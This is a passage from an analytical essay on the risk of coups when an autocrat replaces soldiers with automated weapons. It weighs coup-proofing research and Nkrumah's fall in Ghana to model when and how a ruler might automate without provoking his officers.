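|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 → 0 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate which rulers would be most tempted to automate. A ruler with dangerous enemies and disloyal officers can accept quite a high risk from his controllers, while one who is already fairly safe has little to gain. If *g* were above 0.23, automation would leave the ruler in the last row worse off even if it made ordinary coups impossible.

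A limit of 0.15 covers the whole period, so over a reign of 16 years it allows a risk of only about 1 percent a year. Nobody has the data to estimate *g*, and a ruler who trusted his chief engineer would probably guess too low, as the Ba'th party did with Kzar.

The limit also applies to the combined risk from everyone who controls the force. If five people could each seize it alone, the chance of each doing so would have to be less than about 3 percent. If seizing it took any two of them acting together, the ruler could accept about a 14 percent chance that each was willing. These figures assume that their loyalties are independent, which is doubtful if they are colleagues or relatives. Requiring more approvals also makes the force easier to paralyse. If all five had to approve an order, any one of them could prevent the ruler from defending himself.

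In the formula, a controller is equally dangerous whether the machines are good or bad. A takeover might instead be more likely to succeed with better machines, so that its chance is *g* times *c*², like that of an ordinary coup. Automation would then help the ruler as long as *g* was below about 0.3, twice the earlier limit, but he would no longer choose a fully competent force. With *g* at 0.15, he would do best with a competence of about 0.64 and would survive with probability 0.80. He might limit the force to that level by keeping its ammunition in guarded depots, or by making the machines stop whenever they lost contact with the palace.

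## Could a ruler automate his army without provoking a coup?

Even a ruler with completely trustworthy controllers could not replace his army overnight. For some years he would have both machines and soldiers, and the army's officers could see that he was preparing to replace them. Their power to overthrow him would be shrinking, so they would have a reason to attempt a coup while they still could.

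No government has tried to automate its army, so the effects are conjecture. But many rulers have built up a new guard or militia at the army's expense, and how army officers responded is the closest guide available.

### Why officers might strike early

Officers would lose their bargaining power as well as their jobs. A ruler has to bargain with an army that could overthrow him, and he hesitates to arrest its generals. Officers he no longer needed would have little protection against pay cuts or a purge.

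Officers might not see automation as a threat at first, because advisory software leaves every post in place and remotely operated weapons create new ones. They would probably become alarmed when the ruler bought machines that let one supervisor control dozens at once, put the machines under a separate command or stopped recruiting cadets. Armoured vehicles have been linked to fewer coup attempts, but tanks still needed crews and commanders, so the link gives a ruler little reason to expect that replacing officers would be as safe.

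*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) models a similar choice. A ruler decides how much to weaken his officers through a purge. They can see what he is doing and have time to attempt a coup before the purge takes effect, so they compare their chance of success now with their chance afterward.

Suppose a successful coup is worth 10 units to the officers and a failed one nothing. Their chance of success is 40 percent today, so a coup is worth 4. Automation will cut that chance to 10 percent, making a coup worth only 1. The ruler could promise to keep paying them 4 units after the machines arrive, but by then 1 unit would be enough to keep them from rebelling. They can't hold him to the promise, so they attempt a coup now. A promise to stop automating halfway has the same problem, because each new machine leaves the officers less able to punish him for breaking it.

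The ruler has an opportunity to automate if his officers are temporarily weak. Suppose a coup has a 10 percent chance of success this year, but that chance would normally recover to 40 percent. If he introduces just enough machines to hold it at 10 percent, the officers gain nothing by acting early. If he tries to push it lower, they will attempt a coup. In this model, a ruler can stop his officers from regaining power but cannot safely make them weaker than they already are. The model has only two periods, though, and a ruler with a long reign might find several such opportunities.

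Sudduth tested her argument with data on military purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. The data support her prediction that rulers purge officers when a coup is temporarily less likely to succeed, particularly just after taking power in a coup.

In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to obey the replacement, who had no time to take control of it, and within 17 hours it had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. A ruler who provoked his army after ordering machines but before receiving them would be just as unprotected.

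### What happens when rulers create a new force

Erica De Bruin has done the most thorough work on how armies react to rival forces. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with rival forces, but are no less common. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

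She also examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to see how counterbalancing defeats them. Counterbalancing seems to work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it hard for plotters to co-ordinate. Members of a presidential guard expect a new military government to disband or demote them, and the plotters cannot convincingly promise otherwise.

Machines would not fear being disbanded, so an automated guard would resist a coup only if its software and controllers made it. Those controllers might have less to fear from a coup than human guardsmen, since a new government would need someone to run the machines, so plotters could offer them a more believable deal. An automated guard might provoke the army as much as a human one but resist a coup less reliably.

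The risk of a coup also seems to depend on the type of force a ruler creates. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, which summarises De Bruin's 2020 book, new popular militias and intelligence services increase the risk of a coup attempt the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no significant effect. Rulers survived after creating paramilitary police in Sierra Leone and Cuba, but fell after creating a militia in Mali and a presidential guard in Ghana.

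De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out the alternative explanation that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. Kyzym's finding that dictators counterbalance more after failed coups makes this more plausible.

Gutmann, an economist who reviewed the book, says his own research also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. But Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, estimate that dividing the armed forces deters coup attempts until there are about two equally strong organisations, and that further division does not. These results may be partly compatible with De Bruin's, because a second army might deter plots once it is established, even if creating it provokes them. If so, a ruler who already has two forces would do better to automate one of them than to add a third.

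A rival force can also make a coup attempt bloodier. De Bruin found that coup attempts do not usually lead to civil war, but that they are more likely to when the ruler has such a force. She contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war.

### Ghana's guard regiment

When Ghana became independent in 1957, 209 of its army's 238 officers were British. Kwame Nkrumah, the country's leader, relied on them as protection against a coup (Baynham 1985, *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*). He later explained that British officers were unlikely to join one, partly because of the political trouble it would cause Britain. But their presence embarrassed him because he wanted to lead the liberation of Africa, and he dismissed them in September 1961.

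In August 1962, an attacker wounded Nkrumah with a grenade. Nkrumah then ordered his guard regiment, which had been largely ceremonial, to expand from one battalion to two. The Soviet Union supplied trainers and most of the equipment, including armoured cars and field artillery. In July 1965, he formally removed the guard from the army's command and dismissed the army's two most senior officers.

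By February 1966, Nkrumah's guard had only about 50 officers and 1,200 men, too few to replace an army that had been 5,700 strong even at independence. But regular officers had heard of plans to enlarge the guard to between three and five battalions. On 24 February they overthrew Nkrumah, attacking the new security units first. Baynham concludes that they acted largely to stop the army from withering away.

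Much of this evidence comes from officers who took part in the coup or served the governments that followed, and they had reason to present the coup as self-defence. They also had other grievances. According to Africa Report (1966), the coup's leader, Emmanuel Kotoka, said Nkrumah fell partly because he wanted to send the army to fight the white-minority government in Rhodesia. Still, the new head of government, Joseph Ankrah, one of the officers Nkrumah had dismissed, publicly condemned Nkrumah's "private army".

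Ghana seems to be an exception to De Bruin's finding that new guards do not significantly raise the risk of a coup. Most guards are too small to replace an army, and officers may tolerate them for that reason. Ghana's officers staged a coup because they thought the guard there would keep growing, and officers watching a ruler automate his guard could easily reach the same conclusion.

### Choosing the moment

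If timing matters as much as Sudduth thinks, a failed coup may give a ruler his best chance to automate. In a November 2025 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Kyzym also uses timing to explain the moderate increase in counterbalancing after failed coups. Kyzym argues that dictators who choose the right moment can divide their forces despite the danger that the army will retaliate, and uses Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples. Timoneda and his co-authors argue that a failed coup gives a dictator both a motive and an opportunity to concentrate power. Many of the officers most willing to act are then dead, in prison or abroad, and the rest have reason to avoid looking disloyal.

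However, a failed coup may not weaken the army for long enough for a ruler to automate it. A ruler can dismiss a thousand officers in a week, as Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, showed with his purges after the 2016 attempt, but he would need years to buy and test machines that could do their work. If he purged first and automated later, his army would be badly weakened in between.

It is less clear that a ruler should begin automating just after taking power. Sudduth argues that a ruler who took power in a coup is briefly safe from another. But Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that attempts cluster immediately after changes of power, and again when a ruler has stayed so long that he has become a lame duck. They may disagree partly because Sudduth considers only rulers who took power in coups,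 while Albrecht includes other changes of power. Some of the early attempts may also have been responses to badly timed purges.

Albrecht also found that coup-proofing lengthens a ruler's time in office. Coups in the region became rarer, but the risk that a ruler would eventually fall to one remained constant, even in coup-proofed autocracies. A ruler would therefore risk a coup during a long automation programme even if the programme angered no one. If, for illustration, the risk of losing power to a coup were 3 percent a year, it would be 26 percent over a ten-year programme.

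### Where to put the first machines

The ruler would also have to decide who received the first machines. The table compares his main options. Both the table and the discussion after it are inferred from what is known about human forces.

| First to receive machines | Who gains power in the meantime | Fighting strength in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Palace guard | The guard's commander and its controllers | Little change at the front, unless the army pays for the machines |
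| Regular army | Officers who command the automated units | Rises soonest, after some disruption |
| New service | Its chief, engineers and suppliers | Probably falls until the service can fight |

A ruler's guard already reports to him and is based where a coup would take place, so automating it would not add another rival force. But its commander could become a danger, as Rifaat al-Asad did with the Defense Companies in Syria. The guardsmen, who are the troops closest to the ruler, would also be among the first soldiers to face replacement. He could reassure them by adding machines without dismissing anyone, though he would then have to pay for both.

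Regular officers would have less reason to object if they received the machines themselves, but they would become stronger before the ruler could do without them. The worked model of the guardianship dilemma shows this risk when the outside threat is 0.3 and the coup danger is 0.4. If the first machines raised the army's competence from 0.42 to 0.7 without making its officers any less dangerous, the chance of a coup would rise from 7 to 20 percent, and the ruler's chance of survival would fall from 77 to 73 percent.

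Officers could also obstruct the later stages of automation, for instance by insisting on a lieutenant for every few machines. In Ghana, Nkrumah ordered party education for the army, but officers quietly opposed the order and the bureaucracy moved slowly, so nobody had enforced it by the time he fell.

Creating a new service for the machines would probably provoke the army most. The service would also compete for money, and Powell argues that counterbalancing weakens armed forces partly by diverting resources from them. A separate chain of command would add to the provocation. In Ghana, the commander of Nkrumah's guard insisted that he took orders only from Nkrumah, while the chief of defence staff protested that an army could not have two chains of command. De Bruin's results suggest that the ruler might cause less alarm by giving the machines to a militarised police force, perhaps because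 soldiers see police work as less threatening to their own role.

A ruler who already has a guard he trusts should probably start by automating that guard, adding machines slowly and keeping the men. This would add little to his fighting strength at first, so starting with the regular army makes more sense if a foreign enemy is a more urgent danger than a coup.

### What might soften resistance

Ghana suggests that good pay is not always enough to prevent a coup. Dowse, in *Military Police Rule*, notes that Ghana's army was not badly paid or poorly equipped by African standards. He doubts that shortages were the main motive for the coup and emphasises the officers' fear that the guard would displace them and their resentment of Nkrumah's interference. A ruler could offer officers generous pensions before automating their posts, but they could still attempt a coup if he paid everything at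 once, and they would have to trust him to keep paying if he paid in instalments.

Gradual change might work better. If the ruler stopped recruiting officers and let the existing ones retire, nobody would have to lose a post. With 20-year careers and equal numbers entering each year, the officer corps would halve in ten years. But officers who foresaw this might still act early, as Ghana's did. The slower programme would also leave the ruler exposed to a coup for longer. On the invented figures above, a three-year programme would be safer than a ten-year one if its yearly coup risk stayed below about 10 percent, ignoring any risk after it ended.

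War could make officers more willing to accept machines that saved their soldiers' lives. Talmadge and Piplani found that long wars between states also tend to reduce the risk of coups. A ruler could present automation as a response to casualties, and might still need every soldier until the fighting stopped. But starting a war for this purpose would be risky, since Ghana's officers turned against Nkrumah partly because they faced the prospect of fighting in Rhodesia.

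A foreign protector might help more if its own people held important posts during the transition, as British officers did in Ghana until 1961. A promise of support may not be enough, since Western sponsorship did not help client dictatorships survive. Soviet sponsorship did, perhaps because the Soviet Union imposed effective measures against coups. A ruler could ask foreign officers to command his remaining soldiers while he automated, but he would need to keep those officers until the machines could protect him. Nkrumah sent his British officers home more than four years before the coup against him, when his guard was still largely ceremonial.
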